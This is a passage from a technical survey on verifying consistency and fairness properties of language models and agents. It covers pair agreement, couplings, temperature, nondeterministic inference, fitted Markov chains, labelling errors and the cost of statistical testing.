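∀σ. ∀σ′. (A_σ ∧ B_σ′) ⇒ |P(F yes_σ) − P(F yes_σ′)| ≤ ε

If two prompts draw "yes" with probabilities p and q, their pair agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). When both probabilities are 0.5, the distributions are equal, but two runs agree with probability 0.5. When the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.85, the distributions differ by 0.10, but agreement is higher, at 0.8075 + 0.0075 = 0.815. With ε = 0.05, the first model satisfies only the lower formula and the second satisfies only the upper one.

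If independent runs on two prompts agree with probability 1 − ε, no answer's probability differs between the prompts by more than ε. An agreement of 0.95 therefore guarantees a gap of at most 0.05. Equal distributions, however, do not guarantee high agreement. If both prompts produce the same 1,000 answers with equal probability, two runs agree with probability 0.001.

### Agreement within and across prompts

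The link between agreement and the squared ℓ₂ distance, which the test for whole distributions used, follows from expanding the square. With pᵢ and qᵢ for the probabilities of answer i under A and B,

Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)² = Σpᵢ² + Σqᵢ² − 2·Σpᵢqᵢ

The probability that two independent runs both give answer i is the product of each run's probability of giving it, so the sums on the right are the probabilities that two runs agree within A, within B and across the prompts. For the model that answers "yes" 95% of the time on one prompt and 85% on the other, agreement is 0.905 and 0.745 within the prompts and 0.815 across them, which gives 0.905 + 0.745 − 2 × 0.815 = 0.02. Direct calculation gives the same result, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, with one term for "yes" and one for "no".

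The agreement across two prompts should therefore be compared with the agreement within each of them, not with 1. In the example, the average agreement within the prompts is 0.825, and a gap of ten percentage points lowers agreement by only one point. Detecting such a small drop takes far more runs than detecting the gap, so when there are few possible answers, it is better to count how often each one occurs. The identity is more useful when a tester can only judge whether two answers are the same.

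*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that a model called Scout repeats its answers about 93% of the time but gives contradictory responses to opposing personality items about 21% of the time. If random variation between runs were the only cause, opposing items should produce contradictions about as often as repeated answers differ, or about 7% of the time.

The identity requires that the judge's notion of "the same" divide answers into non-overlapping groups. Suppose A draws "20" or "30" with equal probability, B always draws "25", and the judge treats numbers up to 5 apart as the same. Two draws from A agree with probability 0.5, two draws from B always agree, and a draw from A always agrees with a draw from B, so the "squared distance" is 0.5 + 1 − 2 = −0.5. Assigning each answer to a fixed category before comparing avoids this.

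### Couplings and shared random numbers

Pair agreement assumes that the two runs are independent. A coupling is any way of sampling two runs jointly that leaves each run's distribution unchanged, and agreement can vary widely between couplings.

| Probability of "yes" for A and B | Lowest agreement | Independent runs | Highest agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.95 and 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.815 | 0.90 |

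If two runs give answer i with probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ, then under any coupling they both give answer i with probability at most min(pᵢ, qᵢ), so they agree with probability at most Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ). Some coupling always reaches this bound, which equals 1 minus the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. The bound is 1 exactly when the distributions are equal, so distributional equality means that the runs agree with probability 1 under the best coupling.

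For yes-or-no answers, using the same random number for both answers achieves the maximum. A number u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The answer to A is "yes" if u < 0.95, and the answer to B is "yes" if u < 0.85, so the answers differ only when u lies between 0.85 and 0.95.

With more possible tokens, sharing a random number can produce much less agreement than the best coupling. Suppose A draws the tokens a and b with probability 1/2 each, and B draws b and c with probability 1/2 each. If the software assigns the lower half of the numbers to the alphabetically earlier token, A gives a when B gives b, and A gives b when B gives c. They never agree, while the best coupling would make them agree half the time. In longer texts, one mismatch also gives A and B different contexts for every later token.

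HyperPCTL and HyperPCTL* cannot express a shared seed by pairing two runs, because both logics treat the paired runs as independent. An engineer can instead build a combined chain, as in conformance testing, that draws the random numbers once for both prompts. The probability of agreement is then an ordinary PCTL property of that chain.

DTL, the logic by Carelli and Finkbeiner, offers another way if the model records its random numbers as propositions, here called seed. Let the system toss a separate coin to choose between A and B. The formula

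P(P(F yes | seed) = 0 ∨ P(F yes | seed) = 1) ≥ 0.9

then requires that, for at least 90% of seeds, the answer not depend on the prompt. If a seed gives "yes" to one prompt and "no" to the other, the inner probability is 1/2.

The choice of coupling also matters in reinforcement learning, where bisimulation metrics measure how differently two states behave. These metrics use the Kantorovich distance, which is the lowest expected distance that any coupling can achieve. Every state is therefore at distance 0 from itself, however randomly the agent acts there. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) uses independent runs instead, so a state's distance from itself is the expected disagreement between two fresh runs, which measures repeatability.

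### Which reading suits which need

Someone who asks twice whether two medicines are safe together needs the same answer both times, so pair agreement must be high. A model that says "yes" half the time under every wording gives the same distribution of answers for each wording, but it is useless as an adviser.

If an irrelevant attribute such as an applicant's name must have no effect, the requirement is distributional equality. Pair agreement would rank the two example models in the wrong order, giving 0.815 to the model that favours one name by ten percentage points and 0.5 to the model that treats both names alike. A lender may want both distributional equality and high pair agreement, since deciding loans at random treats both names alike but is still a poor way to decide.

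High agreement between repeated runs can be a fault in creative work. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give the example of a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time. A specification for such a tool could set an upper limit on this agreement and still require that the user's name not change the distribution of ideas.

Researchers who use models to imitate survey respondents need a distribution of answers close to the human one. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* found that people give consistent answers to paraphrased questions about 85% of the time. Scout did so about 90% of the time, and the other eight models did so 100% of the time. The benchmark therefore uses the human rate as its target rather than perfect consistency.

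Reversing the order of a question's answer options allows a comparison of the distributions of answers under the two orders. For a question about interest in politics, the reversal lowered the share of people who chose one category by about 4.4 percentage points. The share changed by at most 0.5 points in either direction for three models, but fell by 10.6 points for Mistral. A model that ignores order completely would fail to imitate people on this question, although ignoring order is desirable in an adviser.

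*CogGym* (2026) also found that repeated model runs vary much less than people do. On text tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro came closer to the distribution of human answers when researchers asked it to predict that distribution (median divergence 0.11) than when they sampled ten runs (0.29).

### Consistent but wrong

Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's outcome consistency separately from its accuracy. They run each task several times and compute (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on that task. The score is 1, meaning perfect consistency, if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two independent runs have the same outcome with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the score is twice this probability minus 1.

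Two agents with 60% accuracy can therefore score very differently. One that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks scores 1, and its users can learn which tasks to give it. One that succeeds 60% of the time on every task scores 0.04. In Rabanser and colleagues' example, an airline's agent approves the same refund request in three out of five attempts.

With only five runs per task, the formula overstates consistency because it uses the observed success rate. A task with a true success rate of 0.5 scores 0.2 on average instead of 0. Counting agreement over pairs of different runs removes the bias. For example, three approvals and two denials form ten pairs, four of which agree.

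Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, which requires web browsing and file handling, and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. Outcome consistency was low for all models, even with the sampling temperature at zero where the interface allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

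One measure of prompt robustness divides accuracy on paraphrased instructions by accuracy on the original ones. The ratio compares averages, so opposite changes can cancel out. If half the tasks succeed only with the original wording and the other half only with the paraphrase, the ratio is a perfect 1, even though the wording changes the outcome of every task.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured repeated correctness on 544 prompts that people find easy, in families of four related prompts. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when the score required correct answers across repeated tries and related prompts. Some drop is unavoidable, since four independent tries that each have a 97% chance of success will all succeed only 89% of the time.

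The same five models scored 100% on the corresponding measure that counts a task as solved if any of several tries succeeds, so they could solve the tasks but did not do so every time. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Kelly and colleagues kept only seed prompts on which at least one of five models had made a mistake, so these scores do not estimate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions. The scores also do not measure agreement alone, because a model that repeats the same wrong answer fails the test even though its runs agree.

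### Observables for agents

An agent's run contains tool calls as well as a final answer, so a specification has to state which of them must match. Suppose two runs handle the same refund request:

- Run 1: look up the order, check the policy, refund $40.
- Run 2: look up the order, look up the customer, check the policy, refund $40.

| Observable | Do the runs agree? |
| --- | --- |
| Final state of the company's database | Yes |
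| Permissions used (read records, issue refunds) | Yes |
| Set of tools called | No |
| Tools called, in order | No |

The customer cares most about the final state, while an auditor may also care about the order of the steps. Either meaning of consistency can apply to any of the four observables. For permissions, pair agreement is the probability that two runs use the same set of permissions, and distributional equality requires each set to have the same probability under two conditions, such as two wordings of the request.

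High agreement between runs is weak evidence of safety when misuse is rare. If an agent uses its permission to delete records in 1% of runs, two independent runs match on whether they use it about 98% of the time. A direct limit on the probability of deletion is more useful here, and it can be checked using single runs instead of pairs.

### Aligning runs of different lengths

The temporal operator G advances both runs together, so one extra step in either run misaligns all the later steps. In the refund example, G pairs "check the policy" with "look up the customer", and "refund" with "check the policy".

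Programs have the same problem. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *Verifying Asynchronous Hyperproperties in Reactive Systems*, give an example with two branches that produce the same sequence of public outputs. One branch first writes to an internal variable, so its output changes one step later, and observational determinism fails in the lock-step version. Asynchronous HyperLTL solves this by letting runs pause. A stuttering of a run is a copy that may repeat any state a finite number of times before moving on. With β ▷ π for "β is a stuttering of π", the requirement becomes

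∀π. ∀π′. ∃β ▷ π. ∃β′ ▷ π′. (l_β ↔ l_β′) → G (o_β ↔ o_β′)

Any two runs with the same public input must now have stutterings whose outputs match at every step.

Checking such formulas is undecidable in general, even for finite systems. Beutner and Finkbeiner turn the problem into a game in which a refuter extends the runs under "for all", while a verifier extends those under "there exists" and decides when to pause. The formula is true if the verifier has a winning strategy, but the lack of one is inconclusive except for certain classes of formulas.

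Whether pausing helps two runs of an agent match depends on the observable. If the observable is the set of permissions used so far, run 1 can repeat a state while run 2 looks up the customer, and the two then match throughout. If the observable is the name of the current tool, no pause makes them match, because run 1 never looks up the customer. Pausing can also hide a serious error, since an agent that issues the same refund twice in a row may look like one that issues it once and pauses. Including the total amount refunded in the observable prevents this.

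Gerlach, Dobe and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing Asynchronicity to Probabilistic Hyperproperties*, extended HyperPCTL in the same way with AHyperPCTL. Its formulas can quantify over stutter-schedulers, which decide at each step whether a run proceeds or pauses. One use is to ask whether added delays could close a timing leak. In the thread race, pausing thread A for two of its turns when h = 0 lowers the probability that l ends as 1 from 1/4 to 1/16, the same as for h = 1. (The paper's introduction delays thread B in the run with the smaller secret, which would widen the gap.)

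The answer to such a question applies to a program modified to have the right delays, while the original program still leaks. AHyperPCTL also keeps the copies independent, so it cannot express a shared seed. Gerlach and colleagues report that their implementation does not scale beyond a few states.

A tester can align finished runs directly using edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one list into the other. Dividing this distance by the length of the longer list and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score. The refund runs differ by one insertion, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. A specification can then require that two runs have a similarity of at least 0.75 with a given probability, and statistical model checking only needs to check whether each sampled pair reaches that threshold.

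### Measurements of agents' trajectories

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, such as finding an e-mail and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are no longer current. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so all variation came from the models. Across repeated runs, the lists of tools called had an average similarity of 0.87, measured by edit distance. The arguments passed to the tools had an average overlap of 0.69, and the final texts matched exactly less than 5% of the time.

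Part of the difference between 0.87 and 0.69 may come from how the steps are aligned. Yagubyan compares arguments step by step and scores a step 0 when the tools differ. In the refund example, every call that both runs make has the same arguments, but the argument score is 1/3 because only one of the three compared steps matches. The list of tools scores 0.75.

Yagubyan found that 60% of first divergences occurred in the first two steps and recommends monitoring those steps. But the runs averaged only about two calls on easy tasks and three on hard ones, so few divergences could have come much later.

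The success rate was 90.2% on tasks where a model chose similar tools each time and 61.2% on the rest. The similarity of the arguments passed to those tools did not predict success. Yagubyan concludes that varying the arguments is harmless, which is plausible for search phrases and message wording but not for amounts of money. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. An agent can also choose the wrong tool every time, so similar tool choices do not prove success.

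Rabanser and colleagues also compared pairs of runs by how often each type of action occurs and by the order of the actions. The frequencies matched much better than the orders, a pattern they summarize as "what but not when". Only the size of this difference is informative, because under their formulas two lists of actions can never differ more in their frequencies than in their normalized edit distance.

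Consistency also depends on the kind of question. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), DeepSeek answered the same 44 questions about one scientific paper eight times. The average similarity over all pairs of runs was 0.921 for factual questions, such as those about the paper's publication details, and 0.551 for questions that asked for explanations. The 28 pairs come from only eight runs, so they provide less evidence than 28 separate pairs would.

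Abichandani and colleagues measure consistency and also train agents to improve it. A language classifier scores each pair of actions as 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other, and 0.5 otherwise. The divergence from a given point in a conversation is the expected sum of these scores over two independent runs, with later steps counting less. A neural network learns to predict this sum, so calculating the reward during training requires only one conversation.

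In tests with Qwen models, this training reduced the relative variation of the agents' scores in seven of eight settings, by up to 50.5%, and improved final task progress in all eight. Relative variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so some of the reduction may reflect higher average scores rather than steadier behaviour.

The method pairs actions by their position in the run, so an extra step in one run can make later actions look inconsistent. Training also excludes steps that have no counterpart in the other run. For example, if one run stops after three steps and the other goes on to delete a file, the deletion does not increase the measured disagreement.

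## Applying model checking to language models and agents, and what it costs

Zekri and colleagues calculated that GPT-3's matrix has about 10^9632 nonzero entries, counting every string of tokens, including gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) gives a smaller estimate that counts only plausible text. If about b tokens can sensibly follow any given text, the number of states falls from T^K to about T · b^(K−1), where T is the vocabulary size and K is the context length. Leaving out implausible tokens changes the chain, because they have small positive probabilities. Even without them, GPT-3's chain would have about 10^2052 states if ten tokens were plausible at each step. Existing tools therefore build only part of the chain, give the model a very simple task, or fit a small chain to observed runs.

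### Truncated chains and the probability they leave out

LLMChecker, a tool by Gross and colleagues for bounded PCTL checking, keeps the most likely tokens at each step until their total probability reaches a chosen share or their number reaches a cap, and discards the rest. The discarded probability accumulates, so if each step keeps 80% of the probability, five steps keep only 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

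With those settings and a cap of 15 tokens, the tool calculated a probability of 0.0365 that Mistral-7B continues "The player won because" with male-leaning text. In the worst case, all the discarded continuations lean male and the true probability is about 0.7, or higher where the cap discarded more than 20%. A result of 0 can be equally uninformative. BERT produced no useful text from this prompt, and its 11-state chain gave a probability of 0 for both male-leaning and female-leaning text. The Mistral chain had 255,085 states and took about 13 hours to build and check, for only five tokens of text.

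*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) uses the discarded probability to bound the error. If the truncated chain reaches a target with probability P and sends probability d to "unexplored" states, the true probability of reaching the target is between P and P + d. When d is too large, the method expands the most probable discarded branches.

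One study applied model checking to a small GPT-2 model that plans manufacturing steps, with a vocabulary of 53 tokens. One version had 100% accuracy on its test set when it always chose the most likely token, but it assigned more than 9% of its probability to other plans, which a sampling decoder would sometimes produce. The number of states depends heavily on how certain the model is. A version trained on 1% of the data needed an average of 934 states per input, compared with 16 for one trained on 10%.

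*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) scaled the idea up to open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. At each step, the tool expands the most probable unfinished text. It separately adds up the probabilities of finished texts that pass a check and of those that fail. The remaining probability is unresolved. For answers of at most 32 tokens, the tool took about two minutes per prompt.

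The paper reports that BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as sampling did in a toxicity test, where a prompt is "risky" if more than 10% of answers are toxic. However, the sampling baseline counts only the probability of the distinct texts sampled, without a statistical test. For Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER's bounds imply that at least 68% of answers to the average prompt were toxic. With α = β = 0.01, Wald's test needs about five answers to distinguish such a prompt from one with 10% toxic answers. That takes at most 160 forward passes (computations of a next-token distribution), compared with BEAVER's average of 595.

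BEAVER works better than sampling when a model concentrates its probability on a few answers. Estimating one probability to within 0.05 by sampling takes 738 answers, or up to 23,616 forward passes at 32 per answer, while BEAVER was limited to 2,500 passes. BEAVER also removes the need for inner sampling when estimating a nested probability. From 300 random prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in their privacy test were risky for each of the five models.

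None of these three papers checks a relational formula. Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with synonyms such as "athlete" and "jock" and compared the resulting probabilities side by side, without allowing for the discarded probability. Intervals make a sound comparison possible. If the probability is between l_A and u_A for prompt A and between l_B and u_B for prompt B, the gap is certainly at most ε when

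u_A − l_B ≤ ε and u_B − l_A ≤ ε

For example, the intervals 0.30–0.32 and 0.31–0.34 confirm a tolerance of 0.05 with no probability of error. Confirming a tolerance of ε requires the widths of the two intervals to add up to at most 2ε, which is demanding. On the toxicity prompts, BEAVER's intervals for Qwen3-4B were 0.22 wide on average, and two intervals of that width could not confirm a tolerance of 0.05.

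### A language model as the scheduler

A model that chooses actions in a small, known environment is easier to check. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, start from an MDP and let the language model act as its scheduler:

1. Describe the current state in a prompt and ask the model for an action.
2. Convert the reply into one of the permitted actions.
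3. Add the states that this action can lead to, with their probabilities.
4. Repeat for each new state, then give the finished Markov chain to Storm.

One environment is a frozen lake of 4 × 4 squares. The agent has to reach a frisbee without falling into a hole, but it slips sideways two times out of three. Four of the five language models fell in with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

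The fifth, a Mistral model, had a probability of 0, but its chain had only four states. The shortest route to the frisbee passes through seven squares, so this model never reaches it. Always choosing "up" and sliding along the top row would produce exactly these four states, with ten transitions. A safety property should therefore be paired with a requirement that the agent finish its task.

The abstraction causes no error here, because the model's only input is the current state and fixed random seeds make it give the same answer each time. The check therefore covers only one fixed choice of action per state, whereas most deployed agents receive a growing transcript and sample their replies.

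The paper checks ordinary PCTL properties, but its chains are small enough to check HyperPCTL properties too. To compare two wordings of the instructions, an engineer could build a 17-state chain for each and combine them into one 34-state chain, as in conformance testing. Checking a formula with two state quantifiers would then involve only 34² = 1,156 pairs of states.

### Markov chains fitted to agents' runs

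When no model of the environment exists, an engineer can group the steps of recorded runs into a few abstract states and count the transitions between them. In *ProbGuard* (2025), each state specifies which of the chosen facts are true. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) automatically groups similar steps into states such as "plan", "tool call" and "retry", with success and failure as final states.

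Grouping states can destroy the Markov property. Suppose each tool call fails half the time, and an agent always retries after one error and gives up after two. If both errors are grouped into one state, the fitted chain moves from that state to a retry with probability 2/3 and to giving up with probability 1/3. The chain assigns a probability of 0.5³ × (2/3)² ≈ 0.056 to three or more errors, although the agent never makes a third attempt.

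The same chain gives the correct success rate, 75%, but this is no evidence that its states are well chosen. If all recorded runs are complete, a chain fitted by plain counting always reproduces their success rate, because its expected number of visits to each state equals the average in the data. Fitting two chains to compare the success rates of two conditions therefore adds nothing to comparing the observed rates.

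*Measuring the Unmeasurable* tests the Markov assumption in two ways. One test compares the predicted and observed numbers of steps to success. The other checks whether using the previous state as well as the current one improves the prediction of the next state enough to justify the extra parameters. On 15 artificial data sets in which the previous state mattered, the step-count test never detected the problem, while the other test detected it every time. Neither test directly checks for longer memory, such as the effect of an instruction that the agent read twenty steps earlier.

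The method passed on all seven simulated agent frameworks, but the simulated runs came from true Markov chains, so, as the paper acknowledges, this does not show that real agents' runs are Markov. Two of the paper's tables also appear to conflict. For the ReAct framework, the fitted exit probabilities in one table imply a success rate between 29% and 51%, while the other table gives 5.8%.

For rare failures, smoothing adds another source of error. The method adds one imaginary observation of every possible transition so that no probability is zero. With five intermediate states, a state that the agent left 93 times without failing gets a failure probability of 1/100. A check against a limit of 0.001 would fail because of the smoothing alone.

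In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) try to recover the missing memory by arranging the runs in a tree and merging two points only if what follows them looks similar. With enough runs, this method would distinguish the first error, which leads to a retry, from the second, which leads to giving up. But they learned each chain from 20 runs, which is enough to reveal only large differences. None of these papers checks a relational formula on its fitted chains.

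### Statistical model checking with one language-model agent

In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) applied statistical model checking to a simulation of residential segregation. Agents of two groups live on a 20 × 20 grid and move when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. The researchers replaced one agent's neighbour-counting rule with a language model, which read a sentence from each neighbour and called a tool to count that neighbour as similar or different.

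| | Original simulation | With one language-model agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Model calls per run | 0 | 61 |
| Total time | About 2 seconds | 8,917 seconds |

Each call took about 7.3 seconds. The same 20 runs would take about 33 days if all of the grid's roughly 320 agents used a language model and the calls ran one after another.

The two versions had nearly the same share of satisfied agents at each of the 60 steps, and t-tests found no significant difference. This comparison resembles a conformance check, but it had almost no chance of detecting a fault. One of the 320 agents can directly change the share by at most 0.003, while the confidence intervals were up to 0.1 wide. The t-tests also checked for exact equality instead of equivalence within a tolerance.

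Separate tests of the language model were more informative. Of four Qwen3.5 models, the two smallest sometimes misclassified neighbours or got stuck, while the two larger passed every test. Blando and colleagues then used one of the larger models in the simulation. A model that classifies every neighbour correctly behaves exactly like the rule it replaces, so it is unsurprising that the two versions agreed.

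### Labelling errors

All these methods require a way to tell which runs have the property. A program can check which tools an agent called, but deciding whether an answer is toxic or means "yes" usually takes a classifier or another language model as a judge. Even BEAVER's exact bounds apply only to the probability that its classifier accepts the answer.

Suppose a judge labels a true "no" as "yes" with probability a, and a true "yes" as "no" with probability b. If the true probability of "yes" is p, the judge reports "yes" with probability

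p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

If a and b are the same under both conditions, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − a − b. With a = b = 0.1, a true gap of 0.05 appears as 0.04. To detect the same true gap, a tester must reduce both ε and η by 20%, which multiplies the number of runs by 1/0.8² ≈ 1.56.

Unequal error rates are worse because they can create a gap where none exists. Suppose the true probability of "yes" is 0.5 under both conditions, and b is always 0.05. If a is 0.05 for one condition and 0.15 for the other, the measured probabilities are 0.50 and 0.55. More runs only make this false gap look more certain. Error rates could differ if, for example, one wording produces longer and more hesitant answers. Hiding the prompt from the judge removes some of the difference, but not the part caused by the answers themselves.

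Labelling errors also lower pair agreement. If two runs agree 95% of the time and the judge independently mislabels 5% of answers, the labels agree only 86% of the time.

One remedy is to label a random sample of answers by hand under each condition, subtract the judge's labels from the human ones, and add the average difference to the judge's result for that condition. This removes the bias even if the judge's error rate differs between conditions. If the judge is wrong on 10% of answers, correcting a gap to within 0.02 with 95% confidence takes about 1,900 hand-labelled answers per condition, by the normal approximation. Doing this separately for 100 prompt pairs would take about 380,000 labels, or more than 1,000 hours at ten seconds each.

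The specification can also be wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark in which language models translated requirements into PDDL, a formal planning language. Only 25% to 34% of the translations had the right meaning, so an engineer should review any formula that a model writes.

### A worked budget

Suppose a tester has 100 pairs of prompts, each pair differing only in an applicant's name, and wants to estimate every gap in the probability of "yes" to within 0.05. The total error probability is 0.05, so each gap gets 0.0005. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the difference within each pair of runs, requires

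2 · ln(2/0.0005) / 0.05² ≈ 6,636 pairs of runs

for each pair of prompts, or about 1.33 million runs in total. If all runs are independent, half as many are enough.

Estimating an average over random prompts takes far fewer runs, because the tester draws a new prompt pair each time and runs each prompt once. Estimating average pair agreement to within 0.05 takes 738 pairs of runs, and estimating the average signed gap takes 2,952. But if the gap is 0.2 in favour of one name on half the prompt pairs and 0.2 in favour of the other name on the rest, the average signed gap is 0. Gaps of this size also barely change average pair agreement.

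Squaring the gaps, as in the test of individual fairness, prevents them from cancelling, but a gap of 0.05 has a square of only 0.0025. By the normal approximation, estimating the average square that precisely takes about 615,000 runs when all probabilities are near 0.5. This is almost as many as estimating the 100 gaps separately.

The cost estimates use round, illustrative prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, not a provider's list prices. At these prices, a short answer with 500 input and 100 output tokens costs $0.002. An agent task with 50 model calls, each with an average of 20,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens, costs $2.20.

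| Estimate | Runs | Short answers | Agent tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 separate gaps, one value per pair of runs | 1,327,200 | $2,654 | $2.9 million |
| 100 separate gaps, all runs independent | 663,600 | $1,327 | $1.5 million |
| Average squared gap | 615,000 | $1,230 | $1.4 million |
| Average signed gap | 5,904 | $12 | $13,000 |
| Average pair agreement | 1,476 | $3 | $3,200 |

These costs exclude the judge and scale directly with token prices. Discounts for repeated input could lower the costs considerably, since the tester sends each prompt thousands of times. Without parallel calls, 1.33 million short answers would take 112 days at the 7.3 seconds per call that Blando and colleagues measured.

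The full check is affordable for short answers, but testing agents usually requires a more limited check. One option is to estimate a single gap to within 0.1, which takes 738 independent runs and costs about $1,600. Another is to record a transcript up to an important decision, such as whether to issue a refund, change only the customer's name in it, and sample just the next step. Each sample then costs about $0.044, and the full check of 100 pairs costs about $58,000 instead of $2.9 million. The result applies only to the recorded histories, so it misses any effect the name has on the agent's earlier steps.

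## Sampling temperature, serving variation and model updates

The run counts in the worked budget are based on the assumption that runs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Deployed language models often violate this assumption. The distribution depends on the sampling settings and shifts slightly with server load, runs can influence each other, and the provider can replace the model.

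### Temperature

At each step, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token. The sampling software divides the logits by a number called the temperature, T, and makes each token's probability proportional to e raised to the result. If there are two possible answers and their logits differ by g, the preferred answer has probability

1/(1 + e^(−g/T))

For g = 2, this gives:

| Temperature | Probability of the preferred answer | Pair agreement |
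| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.965 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.61 |

For the same model and prompt, a specification that requires a pair agreement of at least 0.8 is therefore true at T = 0.5 and false at T = 1.

Lowering the temperature makes repeated answers to one prompt more alike, but it can make the answers to two different prompts less alike. Suppose that at T = 1, a model answers "yes" to prompt A 51% of the time and to prompt B 49% of the time.

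| Temperature | "Yes" for A | "Yes" for B | Gap | Agreement across A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, the model satisfies distributional equality at T = 1 and violates it at T = 0.1. As T approaches zero, two output distributions that were almost evenly split each concentrate on a single answer, and the two answers are opposite.

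Temperature's effect on longer answers is harder to predict because temperature acts on each token separately. Suppose a model opens its answer in one of three ways, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first opening always leads to "yes" and the other two to "no". At T = 1, the model answers "no" 60% of the time. At T = 0.5, that falls to 53%, and it approaches 0% as T approaches zero.

A tester should use the setting that real users get. If users can choose the temperature, it is one of the scheduler's choices, so the tester has to check several values, and the verdict covers only those values. For one-token answers, a tester who can see the token probabilities can instead calculate the result for every temperature.

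### Why temperature zero still gives varying text

The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software usually treats this setting as an instruction to pick the token with the highest logit, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*. This removes the random draw, so the same prompt should always produce the same text, but in practice the text often varies.

The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Zhang (2025), in *Notes & Learnings*, adds 1230, 23.4 and 23.4 in 16-bit arithmetic, which rounds totals of this size to whole numbers. Adding from left to right gives 1253 and then 1276. Adding the two small numbers first gives 46.8 and then 1277. The order of addition can change a logit in the same way. If two tokens are nearly tied, this tiny change can determine which one the software picks, and every later token then continues a different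 text.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, trace the variation in output to server load, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. They reject the explanation many engineers gave, that parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the order in which its low-level routines, called kernels, add numbers depends on the batch size. The same batch gives the same result every time, but a user can't control who else is sending requests.

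Lu (2025), in *Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports an experiment that drew 1,000 completions of one prompt from the model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero. The experiment produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. Fewer than 8% of pairs of completions therefore match word for word. Agreement on a narrower observable, such as the final answer, could still be much higher.

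Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is a set of batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size but run more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of 61.5% for the original version and 34% on average for LMSYS's own version, which is built into the serving software SGLang. In LMSYS's tests with Qwen3-8B, 50 trials of the same prompt gave up to 18 different texts in ordinary mode and always one in deterministic mode. The deterministic mode also accepts a seed for each request, so draws above temperature zero are repeatable too. A tester who runs such a server can therefore compare two prompts using shared random numbers.

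By late 2026, vLLM, another widely used serving program, had a similar mode. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes it as a beta feature that may be slower, and lists tested models, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. *LLM-42* (2026) instead keeps the fast kernels and verifies the tokens they produce.

Factors other than batch size can also change a model's output. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* presents kernels whose results don't depend on how many GPUs share the model. Ordinary kernels don't guarantee this. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that reusing stored computations for the start of a prompt could change the answer even when every request was sent alone, which ruled out batching as the cause.

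### What serving noise does to a test

The same rounding effects shift the probabilities a model samples from at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) reports running prompts 50 times each in batches of up to 16, mainly on four open-weight models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The probability varied by less than 0.01 percentage points for about 90% of the candidate tokens, and the variation reached 5 points for about 1%. Nearly all the larger shifts affected tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

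The formula for temperature explains this pattern. If a logit difference changes by a small amount δ, the probability p at temperature T changes by about p(1 − p)δ/T. With δ = 0.1 and T = 1, this change is about 0.025 for p = 0.5 but only 0.001 for p = 0.99.

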